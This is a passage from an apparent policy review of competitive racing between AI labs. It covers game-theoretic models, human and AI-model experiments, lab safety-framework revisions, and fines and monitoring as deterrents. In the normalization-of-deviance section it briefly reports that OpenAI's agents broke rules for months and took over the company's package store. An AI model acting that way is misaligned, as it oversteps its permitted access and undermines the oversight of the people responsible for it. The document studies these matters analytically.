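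This part of the model assumes that an unreleased AI model creates no danger, which the Hugging Face break-in contradicts. A larger weakness of the main model is its assumption that both labs always know exactly where the safety threshold is. Nobody can measure that threshold for real AI models. Two labs with different estimates could each believe they were pacing and accuse the other of racing.

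### How much of the speed comes from the contest

Gan tries to estimate the excess speed by modeling three labs, each of which chooses a fixed share of its computing power for research that makes AI models more capable. Another 5% goes to safety research, and the rest serves customers. The labs are passing through a "takeoff", which starts when AI can automate the engineering of AI systems and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Slower capability research gives safety knowledge more time to build up, but it also prolongs exposure to dangerous models.

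A racing lab in the model accepts another month of delay only if it reduces the accumulated danger by about 8.3 percentage points. Waiting longer for profits accounts for 0.25 points of this threshold, based on Gan's figure of 0.25% a month. Another 0.5 points arise because a catastrophe would destroy the value of all three labs, but each lab counts only its own loss. The other 7.5 points arise because a month's delay lowers the lab's chance of winning the commercial prize. Under a common rule, which sets one research share to maximise the labs' joint value, a reduction of 0.25 points is enough to justify the delay.

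| Case | Share of computing power for research | Length of takeoff | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three labs racing | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| No contest for the prize | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Contest remains, but each lab counts all the danger it adds | 3.1% | 37 months | 33% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| Common rule, with at most 12 months' delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |

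Removing the contest closes 91% of the gap in risk between racing and the common rule if it is done first, but only the remaining 39% if the labs have already been made to count all the danger they add. Because the two causes multiply each other, neither figure is the true share of the gap due to the contest. The 65% given in the previous section is their average. When full speed carries a 25% chance of catastrophe, the two figures are 69% and 20%. The common rule almost stops capability research, so "pacing" is too mild a word for it.

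These numbers illustrate a scenario and do not measure the industry. Gan takes the 18 months and the 75% from a forecast by the AI Futures Project, assumes that racing labs devote half their computing power to research, and sets the strength of the contest to produce that half. If labs also race because of their founders' ambitions or fear of China, the calculation attributes that racing to the commercial prize. The method also fails when the chance of catastrophe at full speed is below about 12%, because no strength of contest then produces the assumed half. Surveyed AI researchers give median estimates of 5% to 10%, although those estimates do not assume a full-speed takeoff.

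Gan applies the model to the White House Accord, which requires audits but does not limit speed. If the audits led every lab to raise its safety share from 5% to 25%, the labs would feel safer and raise their research share from 50% to 75%. The chance of catastrophe would then fall only from 75% to 54%. With the same safety effort under a common rule, it would be 4%. This supports Gan's claim that audits alone don't remove the incentive to race. But the model doesn't cover what auditors might achieve directly, such as finding a dangerous flaw before a lab uses an AI model.

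### Dividing resources among more labs

Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, study firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety. Speed improves a firm's chance of reaching artificial general intelligence (AGI) first. Investing resources in safety lowers the risk of "doom" but delays AGI. When the industry's fixed resources are spread over more firms, each firm puts a larger share of its own into speed, so the industry moves faster and a catastrophe becomes more likely.

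Firms race when there are more than a critical number of them, even though reaching the goal has a negative expected value. Dziuda explains in UChicago Harris's account of the research (2026) that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it took part, so the firm may as well try to win. This could also explain why lab leaders ask for regulation while spending billions on development, since a rule that binds every lab would relieve the pressure on each.

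The critical number also determines whether limits on computing power help. Giving each firm more resources always brings the goal closer. But when there are only a few firms, they spend enough of the extra resources on safety to lower the risk of doom, so a limit could make a small industry more dangerous. This result depends on firms being able to move resources between speed and safety. Gan fixes the share spent on safety and so cannot test the result.

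### Deploying at an expected loss

Tan's "suicide region" is a similar trap for just two players. In the previous section's numerical example, the first to deploy takes 80% of the prize at a cost of 1, and there is a 30% chance of a catastrophe that costs each player D. A player would rather go first than second if the prize is worth more than 2.4, whatever the value of D. But it expects to gain from deploying only if the prize is worth more than (1 + 0.3D) / 0.56, which is 12.5 when D is 20 and about 55 when D is 100. The suicide region is the range of prize values between these two thresholds.

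Tan expects a limited disaster to leave the race unchanged, because the winner would still take nearly everything. Sharing the prize would have more effect. At D = 20, guaranteeing the second-place player about 46% of the prize would remove the suicide region, so neither player would hurry to deploy until the prize reached 18.6, the level at which deployment benefits them jointly.

The weakest assumption is that a rival is ready to deploy an equally risky system immediately. Under that assumption, a player that waits gains no time for safety research. If the rival would also wait, as it might in Fudenberg and Koh's model, the player chooses between deploying now and deploying a safer system later, and the size of the catastrophe again affects that choice.

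### Whether more information helps

| Model | Does more information make the race safer? | Are fewer labs safer? |
|---|---|---|
| Armstrong and colleagues | No, ignorance is safest | Usually |
| Emery-Xu and colleagues | Public knowledge is safer than private unless small leads are decisive | Two players only |
| Fudenberg and Koh, with changeable speeds | Yes, if it exposes a secret race sooner | Two players only |
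| Fudenberg and Koh, with permanent stopping | Usually, but it can backfire when trust is limited | Two players only |
| Gan | Yes, if labs share all their research findings | Yes, in the cases calculated |
| Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues | — | Yes |
| Tan | Early in the race, but not near the end | Two players only |

Much of the disagreement about information comes from different assumptions about what labs can do with it. In *Racing to the Precipice*, a team makes its only decision after learning how capable its rivals are, so finding out that a rival is close can only give it a reason to cut corners. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, a lab sees whether its rival is still holding back, which gives it a reason to keep holding back too. A regulator could therefore start by promptly telling each lab whether the others are keeping to an agreed pace, without publishing how capable their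 unreleased models are.

The two kinds of information are hard to separate, because an evaluator judges a lab's pace partly from its models' scores, as METR did at Anthropic. But an evaluator could keep the scores private and tell rivals only whether the lab had stayed within the limit.

The race also depends on how much labs trust each other to stop. In *Racing to Ruin*, a lab that stops can never restart, and its rival learns of the stop after a random delay. When delays are very long, both labs may race until disaster strikes. When delays are short, they stop, but each would prefer the other to stop first. Fudenberg and Koh then let each lab suspect that its rival will never stop. With moderate trust, somewhat shorter delays can make matters worse, because each lab loses less by waiting for its rival to stop first. Much shorter delays make an early stop possible again. A small improvement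 in monitoring might therefore do harm even though a large one would help, but the danger should be smaller if labs can resume after a pause.

Tan expects monitoring to calm a race while every player is far from the goal. Near the end, a player that sees its rival about to win may rush out an unsafe system. This is most plausible if second place is worth almost nothing, so Tan recommends combining monitoring with a shared prize.

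Gan considers the most extreme case, in which labs publish all their capability research immediately. No lab can then get ahead, and each adds to a danger that they all bear in full, so they slow to the pace of the common rule. Gan accepts that real labs would publish late, keep some work private and help foreign rivals. The result is useful mainly for showing how strongly the speed of development depends on labs' hope of gaining a private lead.

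### Whether fewer labs are safer

In most models that vary the number of labs, having fewer labs is better. In Gan's calibration, two racing labs face a 53% chance of catastrophe, three face 75% and four face 81%. These figures assume that adding a lab at the same speed leaves the industry's total danger unchanged, so the whole increase comes from each lab racing harder. If each lab instead adds its own danger, labs may slow down as others join, but the total risk still rises in each case Gan calculated, from one lab to five.

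Researchers disagree about what one careful lab can achieve. According to UChicago Harris, Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that rivals should slow down if one company convincingly commits to moving more cautiously. In Gan's model, when one of two labs slows slightly, the other always slows a little too. With three labs, the others slow only if the prize is more than 3 times what a losing lab keeps, and with five it must be more than 15 times. Below these thresholds, they speed up. In Gan's main example, the prize is exactly 3 times what a loser keeps, which is the threshold for three labs. Even when one lab almost stops its research, the others cut theirs only from 50% to 35%, and the industry gets 27% of the benefit of a common rule.

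Armstrong and colleagues recommend encouraging teams to merge. In Gan's model, merging all three labs would slow development to the pace of the common rule, but the rule would achieve the same pace while keeping the labs separate. Keeping them separate matters because these models leave out much of the harm a single dominant lab could do, such as charging high prices or abusing its power. A lone lab would also still take risks with other people's lives. In *Racing to Ruin*, a monopolist keeps advancing until the danger to its own profits outweighs the growth, ignoring the losses of everyone outside the company.

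## Evidence from experiments and from what companies did

The models in the previous section assume that players work out what is in their interest and then do it. Researchers have tested this by putting people, and later AI models, into a simplified race. The labs have also left a record of what they did and when, mostly in the safety policies they have published and rewritten since 2023.

### People in a two-player race

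*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, released by Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han in July 2026, describes an experiment with 471 people recruited through Prolific, a website that supplies paid research participants. The 340 who finished played in anonymous pairs, with each player running a company in a technological race. In every round, both players chose simultaneously between safe development, which moved their company forward 1 step, and unsafe development, which moved it 1.5 steps. From round five onwards, each round had a 20% chance of being the last, so players could not time a burst of unsafe development for the end. The expected length was nine rounds.

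The company ahead at the end won 100 points, worth £2, and tied players split them. Players also earned up to 2.4 points a round. Each unsafe move raised the player's risk of a setback that would wipe out everything earned in the race. This risk was the share of unsafe moves multiplied by a maximum, p, which the experimenters set at 10%, 60% or 90%. Only winners and tied players faced it.

Two players who are always safe therefore expect 50 + 9 × 1 = 59 points each. Two who are always unsafe expect (50 + 9 × 2)(1 − p) = 68(1 − p) each, which is less than 59 once p exceeds about 13%. If one player is always unsafe and the other is always safe, the unsafe player wins outright and expects (100 + 9 × 2.4)(1 − p) = 121.6(1 − p), while the safe player gets 9 × 0.6 = 5.4.

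| Maximum risk (p) | Unsafe against safe (T) | Both safe (R) | Both unsafe (P) | Safe against unsafe (S) | Game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 109.4 | 59 | 61.2 | 5.4 | Deadlock |
| 60% | 48.6 | 59 | 27.2 | 5.4 | Stag hunt |
| 90% | 12.2 | 59 | 6.8 | 5.4 | Stag hunt |

None of the three treatments is a prisoner's dilemma for players who make the same move every round, because that would require a maximum risk between about 13% and 51%. But players could switch moves, and a single unsafe move against a rival who is always safe wins the race by half a step. In a nine-round game with a maximum risk (p) of 90%, a player who does this has a 10% risk of a setback and an expected score of about 99 points. A little unsafe play is therefore tempting at every level of risk because, as in *Racing to the Precipice*, even the smallest lead wins the whole prize.

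Fernández Domingos and Han registered their main predictions in advance, and the data did not support them. They expected players to be safer when p was 90% than when it was 60%, but people chose unsafe development 56% of the time in both cases, with a negligible difference of 0.03 standard deviations. A player's taste for gambling, measured beforehand, did not predict unsafe choices either. In the 10% treatment, which the experimenters added later, people chose unsafe development 64% of the time, about a third of a standard deviation more.

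The rival's last move mattered more. The odds that a player chose unsafe development were about 2.3 times as high after the rival made an unsafe move, equivalent to a rise from a 50% chance to 70%.

The finding in the paper's title is weaker. A player's position in the race had no clear effect in the simpler analysis, and an effect appeared only when the researchers let it vary with the previous round's moves. If both players had just chosen safely, each extra step of lead was associated with about 26% lower odds of an unsafe choice, a difference that was barely statistically significant. If the player had just chosen unsafely and the rival safely, the estimated odds rose with the lead instead. Fernández Domingos and Han acknowledge that all these analyses of the race's history were exploratory and do not establish causes.

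### AI models in the same race

In August 2026 the same two researchers and a larger team had AI models play the game. *Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, 2026) compared the first five rounds of 420 model performances with those of the 340 people.

| Player | Unsafe choices in rounds 1 to 5 |
|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 17% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 22% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 33% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 54% |
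| People | 56% |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 73% |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | 83% |

A seventh model, Gemini-3.5-Flash-Lite, fell between the other two Gemini models. The averages don't show how uniformly each model played. When the researchers grouped similar sequences of moves, they found eleven patterns. People used all eleven, while Claude Opus 5 used two and GPT-5-nano played one of three patterns 95% of the time.

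Claude Opus 5 chose unsafe development almost every time when p was 10% and almost never when it was 90%, which is close to the best strategy given the payoffs. People adjusted to p far less. Claude Sonnet 5 resembled people in one respect, since its rival's last move was the best predictor of its own next move. For GPT-5-nano, the rival's last move predicted almost nothing.

Instructions in the prompt affected the models' choices much more than anything in the game did. When the prompt described the company's executive as very willing to take risks instead of very cautious, the share of unsafe choices rose by 51 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. Such a description tells the model how to play, so the result is little evidence of any attitude to risk the model may have of its own.

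The team also tried races with three, four and five players. GPT-5-nano was unsafe 16%, 27% and 22% of the time, and GPT-5.4-nano 84%, 87% and 84%. Most of the economic models predict that each added competitor makes the others less careful, but neither rate rose steadily. This is a poor test of the prediction, however, because adding a player also changed the payoffs.

The models may not have understood the game. Pham and colleagues audited one, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which is small and old by current standards. It recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time, but reconstructed the state of the race correctly only 37% of the time and calculated expected payoffs correctly only 17% of the time. Presenting the same game with a different story, with letters in place of the words "safe" and "unsafe", shifted its play by up to 34 percentage points. The stronger models may well do better, but the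 researchers did not audit them.

### From a £2 prize to a company

The percentages from the experiment cannot be used to estimate how often labs cut corners, because the players faced different conditions. They were volunteers playing for £2, with no investors, no staff who might resign and no regulator. They could not talk to each other or make agreements. They saw exactly what their rival had just done, whereas a lab may not learn for months what another has built. The setback affected only the player who caused it, and only if that player won or tied, while an AI catastrophe would affect everyone.

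The experiment is more useful as evidence of how people respond to rivals. People with no stake in AI, no ideology about it and almost nothing to gain still tended to match a rival's unsafe move. They were also more likely to switch to safe development after a rival had been safe. Fudenberg and Koh's account of how labs could keep pacing each other depends on responses of this kind.

The results from AI models are a weaker guide to how companies behave, because a sentence in the prompt can affect a model's choices more than the risk of losing everything does. The results would be directly relevant if a lab let AI agents decide how long to test a system or when to release it, and an auditor would then need to read the agents' instructions.

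### Safeguards that depend on rivals

Several labs' safety frameworks include provisions for responding to what rival labs do. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored the frameworks of twelve companies on 65 criteria drawn from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and the median was 18%. The weaknesses they identify include clauses that measure a developer's risk against that of its competitors.

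| Developer | How rivals enter the framework |
|---|---|
| Anthropic, before February 2026 | It might lower its required safeguards if rivals lacked equivalent ones, so that its own contribution to the risk was small. It would then acknowledge the overall danger and press the US government to act |
| Google DeepMind, from version 3 in 2025 | It may weigh how much risk a model adds relative to competitors' models when deciding on release |
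| Meta | A threshold applies only if the model would "uniquely enable" a threat |
| OpenAI, from April 2025 | It may adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It must first confirm that the danger has changed, announce the adjustment and stay more protective than the rival |

Fear of losing customers is an obvious motive for such clauses, but some of them also have a reasonable argument behind them. If anyone can already use an unguarded model to help make a weapon, strict controls on a second model will inconvenience honest users and stop few attackers. This argument doesn't apply to loss of control, because a second uncontrolled system adds its own danger whatever the first one does. A clause that covers both kinds of risk lets a lab apply the argument to loss of control anyway.

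Small increases in risk can also accumulate. Suppose that five labs in turn each release a model that adds 10% to the existing risk, and each considers that increase acceptable. After one round the risk is 1.1^5, or about 1.6, times its original level, and after two rounds it is about 2.6 times. Stelling and colleagues raise the concern that standards could weaken collectively in this way. They also report the Frontier Model Forum's answer, that fixed thresholds could put a careful developer at a disadvantage if its competitors go ahead with weaker safeguards.

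A clause that lets a lab relax its safeguards does not show that the lab has done so. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) says that the situation the company fears, in which one developer pauses while others continue without strong protections, had not arisen as of July 2026. The clauses are better evidence of what the labs expect from one another than of safeguards they have already relaxed.

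### How Anthropic dropped its promise to pause

Anthropic's policy has the best-documented history. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the first version, from September 2023, committed the company to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of capability. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy dangerous models without such protections. On 24 February 2026, the company replaced that commitment with a policy that separates what it will do regardless of others from what it recommends for the whole industry. It does not promise to follow the recommendations if other companies do not.

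Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons when it announced the change. First, its capability thresholds had turned out to be ambiguous. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could not rule out danger, but those results did not prove that the models were dangerous. Second, the political climate had turned against regulation. Third, one company might be unable to provide some of the protections that more capable models would need. Anthropic cited a RAND report that called the highest standard of security for model weights "currently not possible".

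Anthropic's representatives were blunter about competition. One executive told Time that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses* reports that the company cited "heightened competition" and the lack of effective regulation in a statement to Business Insider. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thinks that blaming competitive pressure oversimplifies the story but isn't wrong. He adds that many close observers believe Anthropic broke its word.

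Competition is hard to separate from the other explanations because each of them depends on it. Ambiguous tests are a reason to leave a wider margin of safety, as Anthropic had done before. A company that has promised to wait for adequate protection must wait, even if that protection is impossible for now. Waiting indefinitely is intolerable because competitors will not wait. A monopolist with the same ambiguous tests and unattainable security standard could have kept the promise and taken its profits later. So competition was probably a necessary part of the decision, though blaming rivals is also the most flattering explanation a company can give for a choice that protects its revenue.

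Under the new policy, rivals' positions can also require Anthropic to be more cautious. If Anthropic has or will soon have a highly capable model, and has clear evidence that no competitor has or will soon have one, it commits to delaying development as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, it commits to matching or exceeding their protections, and to delaying development until it does.

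Neither condition looks easy to meet. The leading models are nearly indistinguishable, so a clear lead will be rare. The second condition fails if even one competitor is careless, or merely secretive. Anthropic accepts that it will often lack the information to tell whether a condition applies. It also writes that it would strongly consider pausing in other cases, but outsiders could not hold the company to this statement of attitude.

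The same rewrite also introduced regular risk reports and outside review of some of them. Without these, METR would have had no report to criticise in the autumn. A revision in April 2026 gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body outside the company's board, the power to approve the choice of reviewers.

### Vaguer wording at other labs

Stelling and colleagues compared the frameworks that Google DeepMind and xAI revised in 2025 with the earlier versions. xAI committed in February to have outside experts test its safeguards, but its August version says only that it "may" give such experts fuller versions of its publications. The February version also promised to notify law enforcement immediately in an emergency, while the August version says xAI "may" do so. Google DeepMind had defined one threshold as AI that sped up research substantially, for example to twice the rate of 2020 to 2024.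 Its new version omits the factor of two and the dates. Outsiders can dispute a specific number, as the argument over Anthropic's figure of 1.97 showed.

Neither company published a clear justification for its changes. Competition could be the cause, but so could SB 53, which lets California fine a developer for violating its own framework. The bill was moving through the legislature while the two companies were rewriting theirs. A lawyer who expected it to pass would have advised replacing "will" with "may" even at a company with no rivals. If that is what happened, a law that enforces voluntary promises gives companies a reason to promise less, and legislators would need to set a minimum themselves.

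OpenAI's record is mixed in a different way. The first version of its Preparedness Framework, in December 2023, included a dedicated effort to find kinds of risk that nobody had yet listed. Stelling and colleagues find that such commitments have since almost vanished across the industry. In April 2025, when OpenAI added its clause about rivals, it also moved persuasion from the framework's tracked risks to other policies. Yet in the same year several developers added sections on harmful manipulation, misalignment and models that copy themselves, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). Competition alone cannot explain why labs in the same race moved in opposite directions on the same risk.

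### Less time to test

OpenAI spent about six months on the safety of GPT-4 before releasing it in March 2023. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that the company was giving staff and outside groups only days to test its newest models, and linked this to pressure to stay ahead of rivals. OpenAI replied that it had made testing more efficient, partly through automation.

Both accounts can be true. Automated tests run faster, and a model that improves slightly on its predecessor needs less study than GPT-4 did. But automation does little to speed up tests that depend on people slowly finding out what a model can do. A few days is also far less than the 20 business days that the European code now recommends for outside evaluators.

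In October 2024, Anthropic openly loosened its timetable for fully assessing a model, allowing six months of accumulated improvements between assessments, up from three. It explained in its changelog that the shorter interval had forced teams to test often at the expense of testing well. That is plausible, and the change may have improved the assessments, but it also lengthened the time in which a new danger could go unnoticed.

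Testing can become inadequate even when nobody shortens it. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial of whether its models help people with biological work, and found that such studies take so long that more powerful models are available by the end. If a trial takes six months and a lab releases a new model every three months, the results apply to a model two generations old.

### Drift or learning

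Organisations can lower their standards without anyone deciding to. The sociologist Diane Vaughan called this the normalization of deviance after studying the loss of the space shuttle Challenger. Engineers had seen hot gas erode the seals of the booster rockets on earlier flights. Each safe return made the erosion look more acceptable, until those who wanted to stop a launch had to prove it unsafe. The seals failed on a cold morning in January 1986, and seven astronauts died.

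Barkett, Kimpton and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* that the same thing may be happening at the labs. They name four mechanisms: pressure to produce, false reassurance from past success, information that gets stuck inside the organisation, and overseers who grow too close to those they oversee. Their closest parallel for a race is the Boeing 737 MAX. Boeing modified an old aircraft because Airbus had announced a more efficient one and a new design would have taken too long. It gave flight software more and more control over the aircraft, made that software depend on a single sensor, and did much of the certification work on the regulator's behalf. Two of the aircraft crashed, one in 2018 and one in 2019.

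OpenAI's handling of its agents in the summer of 2026 partly fits the pattern. The agents had broken rules since May without visible harm, and the company resumed testing two days after discovering that they had taken over its package store. But unlike NASA's engineers, who had at least measured the erosion, the people in charge at OpenAI did not understand what the agents were doing, and their ignorance is enough to explain the decision to resume.

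Challenger and the 737 MAX are also cases chosen because they ended in disaster. Many organisations bend their rules for years and nothing happens. Barkett and colleagues say that their cases show how drift works, not how often it ends in failure, and that the public evidence about the labs is equally consistent with organisations learning under difficult conditions. To distinguish learning from drift, they propose examining what prompts labs to revise their policies and how the wording changes. If labs are learning, revisions should follow new safety information. If standards are drifting, revisions should follow competitive events and the wording should grow more permissive.

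| Change | Direction | Reason the company gave |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, October 2024: longer interval between assessments | Looser | Better tests |
| Anthropic, October 2024: new threshold for AI research ability | Tighter | Risk of unpredictable advances |
| Anthropic, May 2025: security standard no longer covers sophisticated insiders | Looser | Such theft matters little at this level of capability |
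| xAI, August 2025: weaker commitment to outside testing | Looser | No clear reason |
| Google DeepMind, 2025: less precise thresholds | Looser | No clear reason |
| Anthropic, February 2026: promise to pause dropped | Looser | Ambiguous tests, politics, and safeguards one company cannot provide alone |
| Anthropic, February 2026: risk reports and outside review | Tighter | More transparency and accountability |

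Overall, the changes lean towards weaker rules, and a company cited its rivals when explaining the largest loosening. The timing of the May 2025 change is also suspicious, because Anthropic narrowed its security standard in the same month that it first applied the standard to a model. Its reasoning may still be right, since a dishonest employee is a less likely route to a biological weapon than thousands of users who have a way around the safeguards.

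The timing of a revision will rarely show whether competition prompted it, because competitive events are so frequent. If the labs together made 20 major releases a year at random times, any given revision would have a 78% chance of falling within two weeks of one by coincidence. A better test would be whether companies loosen a threshold just as their own models approach it. Anthropic revised its definition of the threshold for automated research in April and again in July 2026, when its progress was nearing that threshold. Despite these revisions, it announced in November that it had met the threshold.

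### Restraint that cost something

Labs have also accepted limits voluntarily. In May 2025 Anthropic applied its stricter ASL-3 safeguards, including filters that block requests related to chemical and biological weapons, without being sure that its models had crossed the relevant threshold. No law required the safeguards, and no agreement bound Anthropic's rivals to adopt them. Anthropic says that some other companies later introduced similar filters, and that OpenAI and Google DeepMind had adopted comparable frameworks within months of its first safety policy. The company has an interest in claiming that it leads by example, but the order of events is documented.

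OpenAI postponed an open-weight model in July 2025 to run more safety tests and released it in August. In April 2026 Anthropic revealed what Claude Mythos could do to other people's software but did not release the model. A company that thought only of the next quarter would have sold it. Withholding it may also have served Anthropic's longer-term commercial interests, because being known for a model too dangerous to release is good publicity and a disaster caused by its customers would have been very expensive.

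In September 2026 Altman said that safety concerns would delay OpenAI's sale of shares to the public, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why AI’s Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*. The delay is a real sacrifice because OpenAI spends so much on computing and needs to raise money, but it does not by itself slow any research. OpenAI may also have had a commercial reason to wait, since public alarm about AI made it a poor time to sell shares.

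These examples suggest a race in which labs will make moderate sacrifices for safety but will not risk losing their place. The simplest prisoner's dilemma fits less well, because in it a lab never gives up anything alone. Anthropic described the cost of its ASL-3 safeguards as reasonable, but it abandoned the promise that could have stopped its development altogether. What labs are willing to give up may change once they have public shareholders. OpenAI and Anthropic were both preparing to list at valuations above a trillion dollars, and AI stocks fell in the week after their leaders called for a slowdown.

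## How shared data and penalties change the incentive to race

A regulator that wants more than moderate sacrifices from the labs can make racing less worthwhile. It can fine a lab that races, or make sure that rivals find out quickly, so that the lab's advantage does not last.

The two-lab example shows roughly how strong each measure has to be. With a prize worth 10, a lab gets 6.8 if it races while its rival paces (T), 4.75 if both pace (R), 3.5 if both race (P) and 1.7 if it paces while its rival races (S). These payoffs are for the case where a lab loses only its share of the prize in a catastrophe (L = 0).

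### How large a fine would have to be

Suppose that a law forbids racing, and that the regulator catches a racing lab with probability d and fines it F. Racing then costs dF on average. A lab gains 2.05 by racing against a rival that paces, and 1.8 by racing against one that races. Pacing is therefore dominant when:

dF > 2.05

To deter racing, the fine F must exceed 4.1, or 41% of the prize, if the regulator has a 50% chance of catching the lab, and more than 20.5% of the prize if detection is certain. When the expected fine is below 1.8, both labs race and treat the fine as a business expense, so the risk of catastrophe stays at 30%. Between 1.8 and 2.05, the game becomes chicken, in which one lab races and the other paces.

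None of the laws described earlier limits how fast a lab may develop AI, so none of them fines a lab for racing itself. Their fines for breaking other duties are far too small to deter racing. If the prize is worth $1 trillion, which is less than the valuations at which OpenAI and Anthropic planned to list, a fine of 41% of the prize is $410 billion. The EU's maximum fine for a developer with a turnover of €20 billion is €600 million, less than 0.2% of that. California would have to prove 410,000 violations at $1 million each to reach the same amount.

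Losing a market could hurt a lab more than a fine would. The European Commission can restrict a model's access to the EU, and if a lab would lose a quarter of the prize as a result, the threat would deter it whenever the chance of detection was above 82%. But the restriction would also deprive European businesses of the model, so a lab might doubt that the Commission would impose it.

Nobody can collect a fine after a catastrophe, which weakens the deterrent further. In the example, a lab that races alone has an 85% chance of surviving to pay, and a lab in a mutual race has a 70% chance. With a 50% chance of detection, this raises the required fine from 41% to 51% of the prize.

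Larger fines also give labs more reason to hide what they are doing. If hiding cut the chance of detection from 50% to 20%, the original calculation would require a fine of 10.25, which is more than the prize. But detection deters labs only if it has consequences. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), which classifies ways to verify and enforce international AI agreements, leaves open what response would be enough to deter a violation.

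### Why late detection matters

So far each lab has chosen only once, but real labs decide how fast to go repeatedly, so each can threaten to race in future if the other races now. Whether that threat works depends on how much a lab cares about future payoffs. Let the discount factor, δ, be the value today of a payoff of 1 in the next period. At δ = 0.9, a payoff of 10 next period is worth 9 now.

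Suppose that both labs play the two-lab game every period. They pace until one discovers that the other has raced, and then both race permanently. A lab that cheats gets 6.8 a period until its rival finds out k periods later, and 3.5 a period after that. Its average payoff, with later periods counting for less, is:

(1 − δ^k) × 6.8 + δ^k × 3.5

A lab that keeps its promise gets 4.75. Mutual pacing therefore holds when:

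δ^k ≥ (T − R) / (T − P) = 2.05 / 3.3 = 0.62

| Periods before the rival finds out | Lowest δ at which pacing holds | The same, if a catastrophe ends all later profits |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.62 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.79 | 0.66 |
| 4 | 0.89 | 0.76 |

In the middle column of the simple version, a lab with a δ of 0.8 keeps pacing if its rival would detect cheating within two periods, but cheats if detection would take four. This is the main argument for prompt safety data. METR's review of Anthropic's August risk report came out 16 weeks after the date it covered. If a period is three months, a rival relying on such reviews would learn of a change of pace more than one period late.

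Sharing data quickly also protects a lab that keeps its promise. In *Racing to Ruin*, a lab that stops first falls further behind until its rival notices, and the danger continues in the meantime. With instant monitoring, competing labs would go no further than a certain point before stopping. Fudenberg and Koh find that when monitoring is slower but still fairly precise, labs may pass that point, but on average by no more than an amount proportional to the delay, so halving the delay would halve this limit.

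Data and fines can partly replace each other. A lab with a δ of 0.7 would cheat if discovery took two periods, but a fine of about 30% of one period's prize, due on discovery, would deter it. Only a fine, however, can rule out racing altogether. If each lab expects the other to race whatever happens, both will race, even if shared data would quickly reveal any change. A large enough fine makes pacing the better choice even then.

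Discovery may be uncertain as well as slow. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models two countries that have agreed to pause. If one secretly resumes and the other finds out in time, both end up in an open race. Otherwise, the cheat keeps its lead. To deter cheating, the chance of timely discovery must be at least (T − R) / (T − P), the same ratio as before, which is 32% with Gan's illustrative payoffs and 62% with those of the two labs. A 32% chance makes cheating a bad bet, but a country that cheated anyway would succeed 68% of the time. A regulator worried about an overconfident lab would therefore want a much higher chance of discovery than deterrence alone requires.

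### When the threat of retaliation fails

The simple version of the repeated game assumes that a catastrophe destroys only one period's profits. In reality it could end the game, and then nobody could punish the cheat. But the cheat would also lose its future profits, which gives a lab another reason to pace. If the example's risks of 5%, 15% and 30% apply anew in each period, and a catastrophe ends all later profits, the loss of future profits outweighs the loss of punishment. The required δ then falls to the figures in the last column of the table.

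This helps only if the lab believes that its own racing adds danger. If it believes the game has a fixed 10% chance of ending each period whatever it does, a δ of 0.95 falls to 0.86, which is too low to support pacing with a four-period delay.

A decisive lead is a more serious problem, because the rival can no longer punish a lab it cannot catch. Let w be the chance that a cheat gains such a lead before discovery and then keeps getting 6.8 a period. The condition becomes:

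δ^k × (1 − w) ≥ 0.62

With a one-period delay and a w of 20%, the required patience, δ, rises from 0.62 to 0.78. If w is above 38%, no amount of patience is enough. As AI research speeds up, a lab can build a larger lead in the same number of weeks, so a regulator needs faster data.

The threat also fails if both labs know when the race will end. In the last period, no later periods remain in which to carry out the threat, so both labs race. Because both will race then regardless, neither has anything to lose by racing in the period before, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier period. If the labs only suspect that the end is near, the same problem arises in a milder form.

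### Developers outside the rule

A rule that binds only some developers gives the rest an advantage. If the regulator can fine only one of the two labs, that lab paces and gets 1.7 while the other races and gets 6.8. The risk of catastrophe falls from 30% to 15%, but the covered lab loses about half of the 3.5 it got when both raced. It would have a strong reason to lobby against the rule or move its research elsewhere.

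Gan finds a smaller benefit with three labs. If one lab limits capability research to 10% of its computing power while the others respond as they like, the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 68%. The same limit on all three would lower it to 52%, so one lab's restraint achieves only about 30% of the benefit of limiting all three.

It also matters which companies in the supply chain the rules cover. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025) models the company that creates a general-purpose system and the specialists who adapt it. Weak safety rules that apply only to the specialists can reduce safety. Suitable standards for both can leave both better off than no regulation, because each can commit to safety knowing that the other must do the same.

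An uncovered developer matters more the closer it is to the frontier. A small company two years behind hardly affects the leaders' decisions. But a well-funded new lab is exempt from SB 53's heavier duties if it has no revenue yet, however advanced its models are. ARI's proposed cutoff, based on training costs, would cover it.

### Warnings that speed up rivals

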